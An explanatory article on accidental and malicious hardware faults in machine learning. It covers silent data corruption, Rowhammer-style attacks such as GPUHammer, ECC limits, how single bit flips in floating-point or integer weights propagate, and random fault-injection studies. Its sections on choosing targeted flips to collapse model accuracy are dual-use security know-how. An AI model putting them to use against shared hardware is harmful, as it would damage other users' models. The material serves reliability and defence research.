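# Accidental and malicious hardware faults in machine learning and their effect on model accuracy

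## What hardware faults are and what separates an accident from an attack

A hardware fault is a physical flaw or disturbance that can make a computer store or calculate a wrong value. Machine learning models consist of numbers, often billions, and training or running a model means multiplying and adding those numbers on chips that are not perfectly reliable. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault at ByteDance, where engineers restarted a training run several times from the same saved state. The training error jumped at different points in some repeats and not at all in others, and they traced the problem to a defective processor. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) at the University of Toronto deliberately reduced a model's accuracy with a program that flipped bits in the memory of a processor the model shared with other users.

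The ByteDance case is an accidental fault, a hardware error that nobody intended, while the Toronto case is a malicious fault, one that an attacker causes on purpose. A given bit flip, meaning a 0 that becomes a 1 or the reverse, does the same damage to a model whether it was an accident or an attack. Accidents and attacks differ in which bits flip, when, and how often.

### The numbers in a model and where they sit

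A neural network is a chain of calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. An input such as a photograph or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations. Running a finished model on new inputs is called inference.

Training sets the weights. The model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), and a formula scores how far its outputs are from the right answers. That score is the training error, or loss. A second calculation then runs back through the layers (the backward pass) and works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. These slopes are the gradients. An optimizer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, using the gradients and some running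 record of earlier ones, the optimizer state. Large runs spread the work over thousands of chips. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, an account of faults at the AI company Adept, reduce one such step to three operations:

1. Each machine computes gradients from its own share of the data and the common weights.
2. The machines add up their gradients, and every machine receives the sum.
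3. Each machine applies the same update to its own copy of the weights and optimizer state.

A wrong gradient in the first operation enters the sum, so all the machines end up with the same wrong weights, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A mistake in the third operation leaves one machine with different weights from the others, which can be detected by a comparison that takes little compute.

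Fine-tuning is further training, usually short, that adapts an already trained model to narrower data. Test accuracy is the share of examples kept out of training that the model gets right. Studies of image classifiers nearly always report test accuracy, while studies of language models often report the loss or scores on sets of questions instead.

Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerator chips. The weights are stored in the GPU's main memory, which is DRAM and holds each bit as a small electric charge. For each calculation, the GPU copies weights into small, fast memories beside its arithmetic units, which do the multiplying. The activations and gradients they produce travel back through the same memories, and in a large training run the gradients also cross a network. Much of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which is multiplying and adding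 done on whole tables of numbers. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites measurements in which matrix multiplication takes 42.8% to 96.6% of execution time in language-model workloads.

How long a wrong value lasts depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every answer that uses the weight until someone reloads the model. A wrong activation during inference usually affects only one answer or one batch. A wrong gradient lasts only until the update, but the change it made to the weights remains.

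### How chips go wrong, and how people make them go wrong

Manufacturing defects are the first accidental cause. A wire may be too thin or a transistor too weak, so a signal arrives late or never changes. Factories test for this, but the tests are short and some bad chips pass. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) divides these "test escapes" into chips that produce errors from the start and early-life failures, whose defects worsen in use until errors appear.

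Chips also age. Charge gradually gets trapped in the insulating layers of transistors and makes them switch more slowly, and current slowly displaces metal atoms in the wiring. Meta (2025) has seen devices fail computational checks only after months of service. In the ByteDance GPUs, the vendor's analysis pointed to resistance drift, in which sustained heavy computation gradually changed the resistance of circuits until they produced wrong results. Researchers disagree somewhat about how many faults originate in manufacturing. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, a study of Google servers, follow the usual view that manufacturing defects are the main source, whereas Zheng and colleagues interpret the late appearance of errors in their GPUs as wear. The disagreement is partly about labels, since an early-life failure is a manufacturing defect that becomes apparent late. Faults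 that first appear around a year after deployment are harder to explain as manufacturing defects.

Heat and low voltage can cause timing errors. A circuit has to settle on its result before the next tick of the chip's clock, and transistors generally switch more slowly when they are hot or short of voltage. Designers leave a margin for this, but if heat, a dip in the power supply or ageing uses it up, the next stage of the circuit stores a value before it is ready. Even healthy chips vary in their timing, and the specialist blog Computer Architecture Today lists this variation among the root causes of wrong results, alongside defects and ageing.

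Radiation can cause faults even in a chip with no defects. A neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the packaging material frees charge in the silicon, and a stored bit changes if enough of that charge collects at one point.

The malicious causes rely on much the same physics as the accidental ones. According to The Hacker News (2025), Rowhammer exploits the close packing of DRAM cells, which are arranged in rows. A program that repeatedly accesses one row creates electrical interference, which makes nearby cells lose or gain enough charge to flip their bits. A voltage glitch is a brief, deliberate dip or surge in a chip's power supply, and a clock glitch is a tick that comes too early. Both keep a circuit from finishing its work before the next tick, as overheating might, but at a moment the attacker picks. A laser pulse on exposed silicon frees charge much as a cosmic ray does,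 but at a spot the attacker chooses. Finally, an attacker can add or alter circuitry before the customer receives the chip, so that it computes a wrong value when some trigger appears.

These methods require very different access. To use Rowhammer, an attacker only has to run a program on the right machine. To use a laser, the attacker must have the chip on a bench with its casing open, and to tamper with hardware before delivery, they need someone in the supply chain.

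### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

Engineers also sort faults by how long they last. A transient fault occurs once and leaves the hardware intact. An intermittent fault recurs under certain conditions, such as high temperature or a particular sequence of instructions. A permanent fault is always present, though it does harm only when a calculation uses the damaged part. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical cause for each type: particle strikes for transient faults, increased resistance for intermittent faults, and electromigration, the displacement of metal atoms described above, for permanent faults.

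Terminology varies across the literature. Meta calls overheating and load-dependent errors "transient", while most researchers would call them "intermittent". Permanent physical damage can also produce wrong results only some of the time. Vavelidou and colleagues found that a defective processor can execute the same instruction twice, on the same inputs and within the same program, and return different results, because the output also depends on what the chip was doing just before. They argue that such defects are the most likely to be missed in factory testing, since a tester would have to reproduce the right conditions as well as the right inputs.

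Many faults have no effect on the output, for example because the next step multiplies the wrong number by zero or the program never uses it. Engineers call these errors masked. Other faults crash the program or trip a hardware check that halts it. The rest cause silent data corruption (SDC), in which the hardware returns a wrong result and raises no error signal. Google gives its cloud customers the example of a processor that calculates 1 + 1 = 3. An SDC can still cause a visible failure later. In another ByteDance case, an SDC corrupted a count of data items, and the program crashed some steps later at a correct line of code.

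### What error-correcting codes check

The standard defence in server memory is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory correct or detect a limited number of bit flips. The common scheme, a variant of the Hamming code, corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two.

Take a word of 64 data bits and add *r* check bits. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. When the hardware reads the word back, it recomputes the checks and notes which ones disagree. With a suitable choice of selections, every single flip produces its own pattern of disagreements, so the pattern identifies the flipped bit and the hardware flips it back. The *r* checks can produce 2^*r* patterns, and these have to cover "no error" plus one flip in any of the 64 + *r* positions:

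2^*r* ≥ 64 + *r* + 1

At least seven check bits are needed (128 ≥ 72), because six are too few (64 < 71). An eighth bit records the parity of the whole word, meaning whether it has an even or odd number of 1s. One flip changes the parity, while two flips leave it unchanged but still make other checks fail. The hardware can therefore detect a double flip but cannot locate the two bits, so it normally stops the program. Three flips change the parity just as one does, so the hardware may treat them as a single error and flip a bit that was correct.

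Memory checks such as ECC test only whether the word read from memory is the word that was written to it. If a defective multiplier returns a wrong product, the memory computes check bits for that wrong product and stores both, so the two match when they are read back. Elsen and colleagues saw this at Adept, where the ECC counters showed nothing unusual while one machine was miscalculating. Altenbernd and colleagues also identify unprotected communication paths as a gap.

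Rowhammer flips bits in memory, where ECC applies, and Nvidia recommended ECC against Rowhammer on its GPUs. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that an attack called GPUThor has put that advice in question.

### The distinction by intent

The formal vocabulary comes from research on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, an error is the resulting wrong part of the system's state, and a failure is the moment when the user starts to receive incorrect service. In an image classifier, the fault might be a damaged multiplier, the error a wrong activation, and the failure a cat labelled as a lorry. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. Machine learning papers often use "fault" for the wrong value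 too.

They then classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault arises during development or use, whether it starts inside or outside the system, and whether nature or a person caused it. Another viewpoint, which they call the objective, separates accidents from attacks. A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to harm the system or alter how it functions. All other faults are nonmalicious, including natural faults that no person caused. The scheme uses "intent" only for whether a nonmalicious person acted deliberately or by mistake, although in ordinary language the division between malicious and nonmalicious faults is also one of intent.

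One paper that classifies faults defines an attack as a malicious external fault, and its examples of physical means include power fluctuation, radiation and heating. In one heating attack, someone warms a memory chip with a hairdryer until it makes errors that let software break security rules. Maliciously altering a chip before delivery counts as a development fault instead. According to the paper, an external fault usually needs a weakness already inside the system. It compares an intruder who exploits a software flaw with radiation that "exploits" a lack of shielding. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker's program is the malicious external fault, and the weakness is the closely packed memory cells, a nonmalicious fault that the manufacturer built in to save space.

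Intent can affect how much accuracy a fault removes, which the classification above does not measure. Let Δ(*b*) be the test accuracy a model loses when bit *b* flips. A random flip reduces accuracy on average by the mean of Δ over all the bits. A flip chosen to do harm can reduce it by the maximum of Δ over the bits the attacker can reach. These two values can differ greatly if most bits hardly affect accuracy and a few affect it a lot. In a hypothetical model with a billion bits of weights, a thousand of which would each ruin it if flipped, a random flip hits one of the thousand with probability one in a million. It would take about 700,000 independent random flips to reach even odds of hitting any of them, while an attacker who knows where they are needs only one flip. The number of such bits in a real model depends on its design and on how the computer represents its numbers.

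Attacks also differ from accidents in timing and repetition. An attacker can wait until a model has passed its tests and gone into service before flipping a bit in its weights, and can flip the same bit again after an operator reloads the weights.

Attackers can rarely flip any bit they choose. Rowhammer, for example, flips only susceptible memory cells in places the attacker's program can reach, and these may not include the bits that would do the most damage to a model. Accidental faults, in turn, are not always random flips. A defective arithmetic unit can corrupt whatever passes through it thousands of times, perhaps in the same bit position, so its errors can repeat as they would in an attack, but without being targeted. Experiments that scatter single flips uniformly over a model therefore imitate radiation fairly well but a defective chip rather poorly.

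### Borderline cases and threat models

Some faults are hard to classify as accidents or attacks. One example is counterfeit chips, which *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists alongside GPU memory attacks as a threat to AI systems. A seller who passes off worn or substandard parts as new acts in bad faith, but wants the buyer's money and has no interest in whether a model later misclassifies anything. Judged by the seller's objective, the resulting errors look nonmalicious, and they would behave like ordinary defects or wear. A counterfeit with a hidden circuit for producing wrong values would clearly be malicious.

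Careless undervolting is deliberate but not malicious. Running a chip at a lower voltage saves power, and running it at a higher clock speed saves time, but both reduce the timing margin. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faults in language-model training, lists aggressive voltage and frequency scaling among the origins of intermittent and permanent faults. Avižienis and colleagues class such decisions as deliberate nonmalicious faults. These typically come from trade-offs over performance or cost, and people often recognise them as faults only after something has failed. Avižienis and colleagues also separate honest accidents from incompetence, and suggest that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which one occurred. If an intruder lowers the voltage by the same amount to cause errors, the physics is identical but the fault is malicious.

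Intent alone does not determine what an attacker can do, so security researchers state a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what access and knowledge they have, and what they are trying to achieve. In Lin and colleagues' attack, the attacker is another customer on a GPU that several users take turns using. They run ordinary user-level programs, without administrator rights or physical access to the machine, and want to tamper with another user's data. The result may not hold if any of these conditions change. For example, an accuracy loss that depends on the attacker having a full copy of the victim's weights does not show how much damage another customer on the same GPU could do without that copy.

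Studies of accidental faults need a similar statement, usually called a fault model, which specifies which values go wrong, how often and for how long. For instance, Altenbernd and colleagues insert intermittent errors into matrix-multiplication instructions only, at rates above those reported for large training systems, and present the results as stress tests. Their experiments can show which errors a training run survives, but not how often those errors occur in a data centre.

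## How a wrong bit becomes a wrong prediction

The damage from a bit flip depends first on how much it changes the number that contains the bit. Because of how computers represent numbers, one flip can change a weight by a thousandth of its value, while another can multiply it by 65,536.

### Number formats

Most models use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. A sign bit makes the number positive or negative, the exponent bits set its scale as a power of two, and the mantissa bits set its digits. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, a proposal for protecting GPU memory, write the value as

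*x* = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − bias) × 1.*m*

Here *s* is the sign bit, *e* is the stored exponent read as a whole number, and 1.*m* is a binary number, at least 1 and less than 2, whose digits after the point are the mantissa bits. The bias is a constant that allows for negative powers of two, and it is 15 in FP16 and 127 in bfloat16, the two common 16-bit formats.

| Format | Layout | Range |
|---|---|---|
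| FP16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 mantissa bits | about ±65,500 |
| bfloat16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 mantissa bits | about ±3.4 × 10^38 |
| INT8 | one 8-bit integer | −128 to 127 steps of a scale |

Both floating-point formats reserve an exponent of all 1s for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity. An exponent of all 0s represents zero and some very small values. All other exponents represent normal values.

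Many deployed models store their weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory, a conversion called quantisation. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026), a study of attacks with electromagnetic pulses, gives the usual formula, *q* = round(*r*/*S*) + *Z*. It turns a real weight *r* into an integer *q*, where the scale *S* is the difference in weight between consecutive integers and the zero-point *Z* is an offset. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5 and *Z* is zero. Then *S* is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.02 becomes the integer 5.

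### How far one flip moves a value

Number the exponent bits from 0 at the low end. Bit *j* contributes 2^*j* to the stored exponent, so flipping it raises or lowers the exponent by 2^*j*. The value itself therefore changes by a factor of 2^(2^*j*):

- A flip from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*).
- A flip from 1 to 0 divides it by 2^(2^*j*).

Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides a number by a factor that depends on the bit's position, as long as the number is a normal value before and after the flip. For the five exponent bits of FP16, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The three extra exponent bits in bfloat16 raise the largest factor to 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38.

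FP16 stores 0.5, which is 2^−1, with an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the value becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. In bfloat16, the same flip changes the stored exponent from 126 to 254, and the value becomes 2^127. The stored exponent of 1.0 is a 0 followed by all 1s, so the same flip produces the pattern reserved for infinity.

| Value and flipped bit | Result in FP16 | Result in bfloat16 |
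|---|---|---|
| 0.5, top exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 1.0, top exponent bit | infinity | infinity |
| 4.0, top exponent bit | 0.00006 | 1.2 × 10^−38 |
| 1.0, top mantissa bit | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In both formats, the top exponent bit is 1 only for values with a magnitude of 2 or more. In smaller values the bit is 0, so flipping it always increases the magnitude. Most trained weights are far below 2, so flipping this one bit can make nearly any weight enormous. A flip that shrinks a value is much less dangerous, because the error can't exceed the size of the original value.

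Flipping a lower exponent bit also makes a number larger if the bit was 0 and smaller if it was 1, which matters for very small numbers such as gradients. A gradient of one millionth in bfloat16 has the stored exponent 01101011, and flipping its bit 4, a 0, multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the gradient is first multiplied by 2^15, its exponent becomes 01111010, and the same flip divides it by 65,536. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this scaling to protect training and undoes it before the weights are updated.

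Bit flips outside the exponent do limited harm. Flipping the top mantissa bit changes a normal value by at most 50%, and each lower bit has half the effect of the one above it. Even if every mantissa bit flips, the error stays smaller than the value. A sign flip causes an error of exactly twice the value. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in bfloat16 matrix multiplications during training, only exponent flips had a measurable effect on the loss.

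Flipping bit *k* of an integer weight changes it by 2^*k* steps, so flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight changes it by 128 steps. The weight of 0.02 in the example above would go from 5 steps to −123, or about −0.48. Flipping the top exponent bit of the same weight would change it to 1,311 in FP16 and to about 7 × 10^36 in bfloat16.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, describe integer errors as additive and floating-point errors as multiplicative. Suppose each bit of a neuron's *B*-bit integer weights flips with a small probability *p*, and the neuron has inputs *x*ᵢ. With the scale included, their formula gives an expected squared output error of about

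*p* × *S*² × (4^*B* − 1)/3 × Σ*x*ᵢ²

They conclude that lower precision makes a model more resilient, but this needs qualification when comparing integers of different lengths. If the weights have to cover a fixed range *R*, one step is about *R*/2^*B*, and the formula reduces to roughly *p* × *R*²/3 × Σ*x*ᵢ² whatever *B* is. At the same flip rate, 4-bit and 8-bit weights should therefore have about the same expected error. Integers are safer than floating-point numbers mainly because their range is limited.

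The scale is a weak point because it is usually a floating-point number that many weights share. If its top exponent bit flips, all those weights grow by the same factor. In a layer with a million INT8 weights, one 32-bit scale and one 8-bit zero-point, the shared values take up 40 of about eight million bits. A random flip has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting them, but an attacker who can reach them can target them deliberately.

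### From one weight to the output

A neuron's output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so changing one weight by Δ*w* changes the sum by *x* × Δ*w*, where *x* is that weight's input. Suppose the FP16 weight of 0.02 has become 1,311 and its input is 0.5. Their product grows from 0.01 to about 655. If the other products add up to 1, the neuron now outputs about 656.

Every neuron in the next layer receives that activation. If the weights are around 0.02 in size, the activation adds an error of about 13, positive or negative, to each neuron's correct signal, which might be around 1.

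The last layer of an image classifier calculates a score for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. A small error doesn't change the prediction if the right class is far enough ahead. If the corrupted activation dominates every score, however, the prediction depends on the weights attached to that activation and hardly at all on the image. The model then predicts the same few classes for almost every image, and its accuracy drops towards that of random guessing, which is 0.1% for a thousand equally common classes. Lin and colleagues saw accuracy fall about this far when they flipped the top exponent bit of FP16 weights.

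The effect of a flipped weight depends as much on the input it multiplies as on the weight itself. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) traced several collapses of a small INT8 language model, OPT-125M, to weights that all multiplied the same activation. That activation reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A top-bit flip that moves a weight by 0.5 would change the output by 3 if the weight multiplies that activation, but by at most 0.1 if it multiplies a typical neighbour.

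### What hides an error and what spreads it

Many layers apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. It would turn an erroneous −655 into 0, so the network would lose only the small correct value, but it would pass on an erroneous +655 unchanged. Sigmoid functions limit errors in both directions because they map every input to the range from 0 to 1, and Bacellar and colleagues rank them as safer than ReLU for that reason.

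Pooling, which image classifiers use to summarise neighbouring values, can also remove or shrink an error. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, so it discards a value that is wrongly small but keeps one that is wrongly large. Average pooling over 49 values would reduce an error of 655 in one of them to about 13.

Normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard size, in one common version by dividing them by their root mean square. If a layer has 4,096 values of size 1 and a fault changes one of them to 655, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 10.3. Dividing by it reduces the wrong value to about 64 and the correct values to about a tenth. Before any learned rescaling, the wrong value can't exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, however large it was originally. Normalisation therefore limits the error but also weakens the correct values, which may be why Ko and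 colleagues describe it as helping an outlier persist, whereas Xia and colleagues credit it with damping errors.

Clipping caps values. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) recommends placing ReLU6, a version of ReLU with a maximum of 6, before normalisation. This limits an outlier to 6 before it can distort how normalisation rescales the other values.

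Most language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. A step called attention updates each token's list using information from other tokens. It scores how relevant those tokens are, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 100%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If an error lowers the last score to −20, the shares change only mildly, to 73%, 27% and practically zero. If an error raises it to 20, that token gets practically the whole share. Softmax keeps the numbers small in both cases, but in the second, the tokens that should have been used have almost no effect.

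Attention can also copy an error from one token to others. Residual connections then preserve the error, because each transformer block adds its result to a running total instead of replacing the total. Ko and colleagues suggest that these features make language models more fragile than image classifiers.

The harm an error does also depends on where it enters the model. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three language models and found that wrong calculations did slightly more harm in the last three or four blocks, where fewer later steps remain to dampen them. Within the last block, errors did the most harm in the step that compresses a wide list of numbers back to the model's normal width. They argue that compression concentrates errors and expansion dilutes them. But this step also adds its output directly to the running total, which could explain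 the result equally well.

Infinity and NaN spread furthest, since any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, but they are also the easiest errors to notice. The attack in *SBFA* (2025) avoids them by keeping the altered weight within the normal range for its layer. One such flip could still reduce a language model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing, so the most harmful flip is not necessarily the one that changes a number most.

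### Average and worst-case damage

Flipping the top exponent bit of the FP16 weight 0.02 changes it by about 1,311, while flipping any of the other 15 bits changes it by at most about 0.3. The average change across all 16 flips is about 82, which is far from the change any single flip causes. Average accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. An average loss of 5% might mean that every trial lost 5%, or that one trial in twenty lost all its accuracy and the rest lost none.

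One bit in every 16 of an FP16 model is a top exponent bit. The probability that ten random flips hit at least one of them is

1 − (15/16)^10 ≈ 48%

Flipping a weight's top exponent bit does not always ruin the model. The enlarged weight may be multiplied by an input of zero, or it may produce a negative result that a ReLU sets to zero. A weight of 0.0001 grows only to about 6.6 in FP16, although in bfloat16 it would reach about 3 × 10^34. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each input, so the corrupted weight may not be used. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests on a bfloat16 Llama model, random errors flipped an average of 1.5 top exponent bits per trial. About 78% of trials should have included at least one such flip, but accuracy fell to nearly random guessing in only 10 of 100.

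Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient format, followed by FP16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. They attribute the weakness of bfloat16 to its large exponent field, but the 32-bit format also has eight exponent bits. Bfloat16 probably ranks lower because those bits make up half of each number, compared with a quarter in the 32-bit format, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit one.

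With floating-point weights, fairly few random flips can do as much damage as one chosen flip. If one in ten flips of the top exponent bit ruined an FP16 model, one in 160 random flips would do so, because each weight has 16 bits. About 110 random flips would then give even odds of ruining the model, roughly a hundred more than an attacker who could choose the bit would need.

The gap between random and malicious flips should be much wider for integer weights than for floating-point weights, because integers have no bit that makes almost any weight enormous when flipped. Random flips also push a neuron's output both up and down, so their errors partly cancel, and the combined error of *n* flips grows roughly with the square root of *n*. An attacker can choose flips that all push the output the same way, so that the error grows with *n*, and can target the weights that multiply the largest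 activations.

Liu and Chen's results fit this argument. They flipped each bit of OPT-125M's INT8 weights with a probability of 3 in 10,000, which works out to roughly 200,000 flips per trial. The model collapsed in only 26 of 500 trials. Yet when they searched the flips in some of those trials, they found single bits that could cause a collapse on their own. Breier and colleagues cite a 2019 attack on integer image classifiers that needed about 13 chosen flips.

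The gap between random and chosen flips also appears in floating-point models. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped only the sign bits of image classifiers. For many of the models, up to 100,000 random sign flips did no consistent harm, while two chosen flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%. A sign flip, like an integer flip, changes a weight by a limited amount. The gap is therefore wide when single flips can make only limited changes, and it narrows when random flips can reach the top exponent bits.

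### A wrong weight and a wrong calculation

Over many answers, a wrong weight in memory does more harm than a single wrong calculation, because it lasts until someone reloads the model. Within one answer, the difference is smaller and can reverse. In Huang and colleagues' tests on programming problems, the models averaged 42.4% without faults. A wrong calculation while the model was reading the prompt lowered this to 40.2%. A wrong weight introduced at the same stage lowered it to 38.2%, because it went on causing errors as the model wrote its solution. On yes-or-no questions, the wrong calculation did more harm when the fault occurred during the calculation of the first output token. That token was the whole answer, so a wrong calculation could change it directly. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% with a wrong calculation, but only to 83.1% with a wrong weight. These trials introduced a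 new fault for each question, so they don't measure how damage from a wrong weight accumulates over many users.

Language models keep results for earlier tokens in a key–value cache to avoid recalculating them, and a wrong entry can influence every later token in the same answer. A wrong output token has a similar effect, because the model's output becomes part of its input for the next tokens. The repeated errors of a defective multiplier can also act like a stored error, except that reloading the weights doesn't fix them.

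## Random faults injected into trained models

A trained model has too many weights and layers for anyone to calculate which bit flips will change its answers, so researchers test for this experimentally. They run the model once without a fault, run it again with a randomly chosen bit flipped, and compare the outputs. An injection campaign consists of thousands of such runs, and researchers use the share that go wrong to estimate how likely one accidental flip is to cause an error.

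### How a campaign works

Most campaigns imitate a transient fault and insert one per run, because two particle strikes are unlikely in the few seconds a model takes to produce an answer. Flipping a bit in a stored weight imitates a memory fault, and flipping one in an activation imitates an arithmetic fault. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) imitate memory faults by flipping two bits of the same weight, because they assume that ECC would correct a single flipped bit.

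Researchers must also choose the level at which to inject faults. At the circuit level, a simulator models the chip's registers and buffers and flips a bit in one of them. This is the most faithful method, but it can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and the design of the newest GPUs is usually secret. At the instruction level, a tool intercepts a program running on a real GPU and flips a bit in a register that an instruction uses. At the software level, the experimenter changes a weight or activation from within the model's code. This is fast, but it only covers faults that end up as a wrong number in the model.

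Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults at the instruction level into six small language models. With one random bit flip per run, 21.7% of runs went wrong on average, and nearly all of these were crashes. Only 200 of the 18,000 single-flip runs (3,000 per model), about 1%, produced wrong outputs, even though any change in the generated text counted as wrong. Crashes typically came from integer instructions, which calculate memory addresses, so a flip there can send the program to an address that doesn't exist. Software-level studies that flip only weights and activations miss these crashes because they don't corrupt addresses.

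With eight flips per run, the share of abnormal runs rose to 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, the expected share would be 1 − 0.783^8, or about 86%. Scattered flips therefore seem to act almost independently, at least when the main outcome is a crash.

Omland, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators*, split the risk from a fault into two factors:

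P(failure) = P(fault occurs during the run) × P(failure, given the fault)

An injection campaign puts a fault into every run, so it measures only how often a fault causes a failure once it has occurred. The percentages in this section are therefore much higher than the failure rates a user would see.

The number of runs limits what a fault-injection campaign can detect. If a share *p* of *n* runs fails, the 95% margin of error is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for a 2% failure rate in 3,000 runs is half a percentage point. If no run fails, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A thousand runs without a failure rule out a rate above 0.3%, but not a rate of 0.1%. This matters when a few runs cause most of the damage.

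### Image classifiers

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) ran an early large fault-injection campaign, described in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They simulated accelerator chips running four image classifiers and flipped bits 3,000 times in each latch, a small storage cell between arithmetic units. They counted a run as corrupted if the model's top-ranked class changed.

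For the classifier AlexNet, this happened in 0.38% of runs with 32-bit floating-point numbers and in 7.19% with a 32-bit fixed-point format, which keeps a set number of bits before and after the binary point. That format had 21 bits for the whole-number part, so one flipped bit could change a value by about a million. Another 32-bit fixed-point format, with only 5 whole-number bits, was 240 times less likely to give a corrupted result. Li and colleagues concluded that designers should choose a format with no more range than the network needs.

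They also calculated failure rates for a chip by multiplying the natural flip rate per bit, the number of bits, and the share of flips that change the answer. The usual unit is the FIT, one failure per billion hours. They estimated a natural flip rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit of on-chip storage. For AlexNet with 32-bit floating-point numbers, the arithmetic latches contributed only 0.02 FIT. The buffers that hold data for reuse were much larger, and a wrong value in one could enter many calculations. With the buffers included, an unprotected accelerator could exceed the 10 FIT limit they cite from the car-safety standard ISO 26262 by orders of magnitude, even if each flip had only a small chance of causing a failure.

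Classifiers also make many mistakes without any hardware fault. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) examined whether these mistakes or those caused by faults are more dangerous. They grouped object classes by how a self-driving car should react to them. Under this scheme, mistaking a bus for a taxi is harmless because the car brakes for both, but mistaking a bus for an albatross is safety-critical. They then flipped one random bit per run in the layer outputs of 30 classifiers, using images that the models had classified correctly and images that they had misclassified.

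They report that hardware faults raise the probability of a safety-critical misclassification to as much as 40%, from around 5% to 10% without faults. These percentages are shares of errors, not of all images. Between 96% and 99% of the flips left the prediction unchanged. On average, 26% of the changed predictions were safety-critical on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, and 37% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. These shares were 4.1 and 2.3 times as high as among the models' ordinary mistakes.

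A mistake caused by a fault is more likely to be dangerous than an ordinary one, probably because ordinary mistakes confuse similar objects, while a huge activation can determine the output regardless of the image. But these classifiers' ordinary errors would cause far more dangerous mistakes in total. The ImageNet classifiers averaged about 75% accuracy without faults, so they got 25% of images wrong, and about 6% of those mistakes were safety-critical, or about 1.6% of all images. A flip changed about 1.9% of correct predictions. If 26% of those changes were safety-critical, they would amount to 0.5% of runs, even with a fault in every run.

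### Language models

In 2023, Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman published a study of language models' resilience to faults. They used a tool that, according to Huang and colleagues, injects faults into the intermediate code a compiler produces. Sun and colleagues cite the study's conclusion that language models are "quite resilient under transient faults", but dispute it.

Their own campaign used more than 13 million injections, mostly into models with seven or eight billion parameters. Performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the same model without faults. That average is consistent with the earlier verdict, so their objection depends on the worst cases and on the text itself. The largest loss was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems with two flipped bits in a weight. Memory faults made up to 13.28% of the mathematics outputs repetitive or meaningless, compared with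 about 1% for faults in the hardware's arithmetic. In most other settings, a wrong output was typically a fluent solution with an error that a user could easily miss, such as a minus sign in place of a plus.

Memory faults did more harm because a wrong weight affects every token, while normalisation often stops a wrong activation from spreading to other tokens. Tasks that require long answers lost more than multiple-choice tasks, 3.2% on average compared with 1.65%, because one wrong token in a long solution can cause errors in everything after it.

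Some tokens matter more than others, though. Huang and colleagues took a single mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the answer. At most steps the model still solved the problem nearly every time, but at two steps its accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that these steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation. They also warn that a small loss of accuracy is not evidence of resilience if the model was already weak. On a test in less common languages, their models scored close to random guessing before any fault, so faults could not lower the scores much further.

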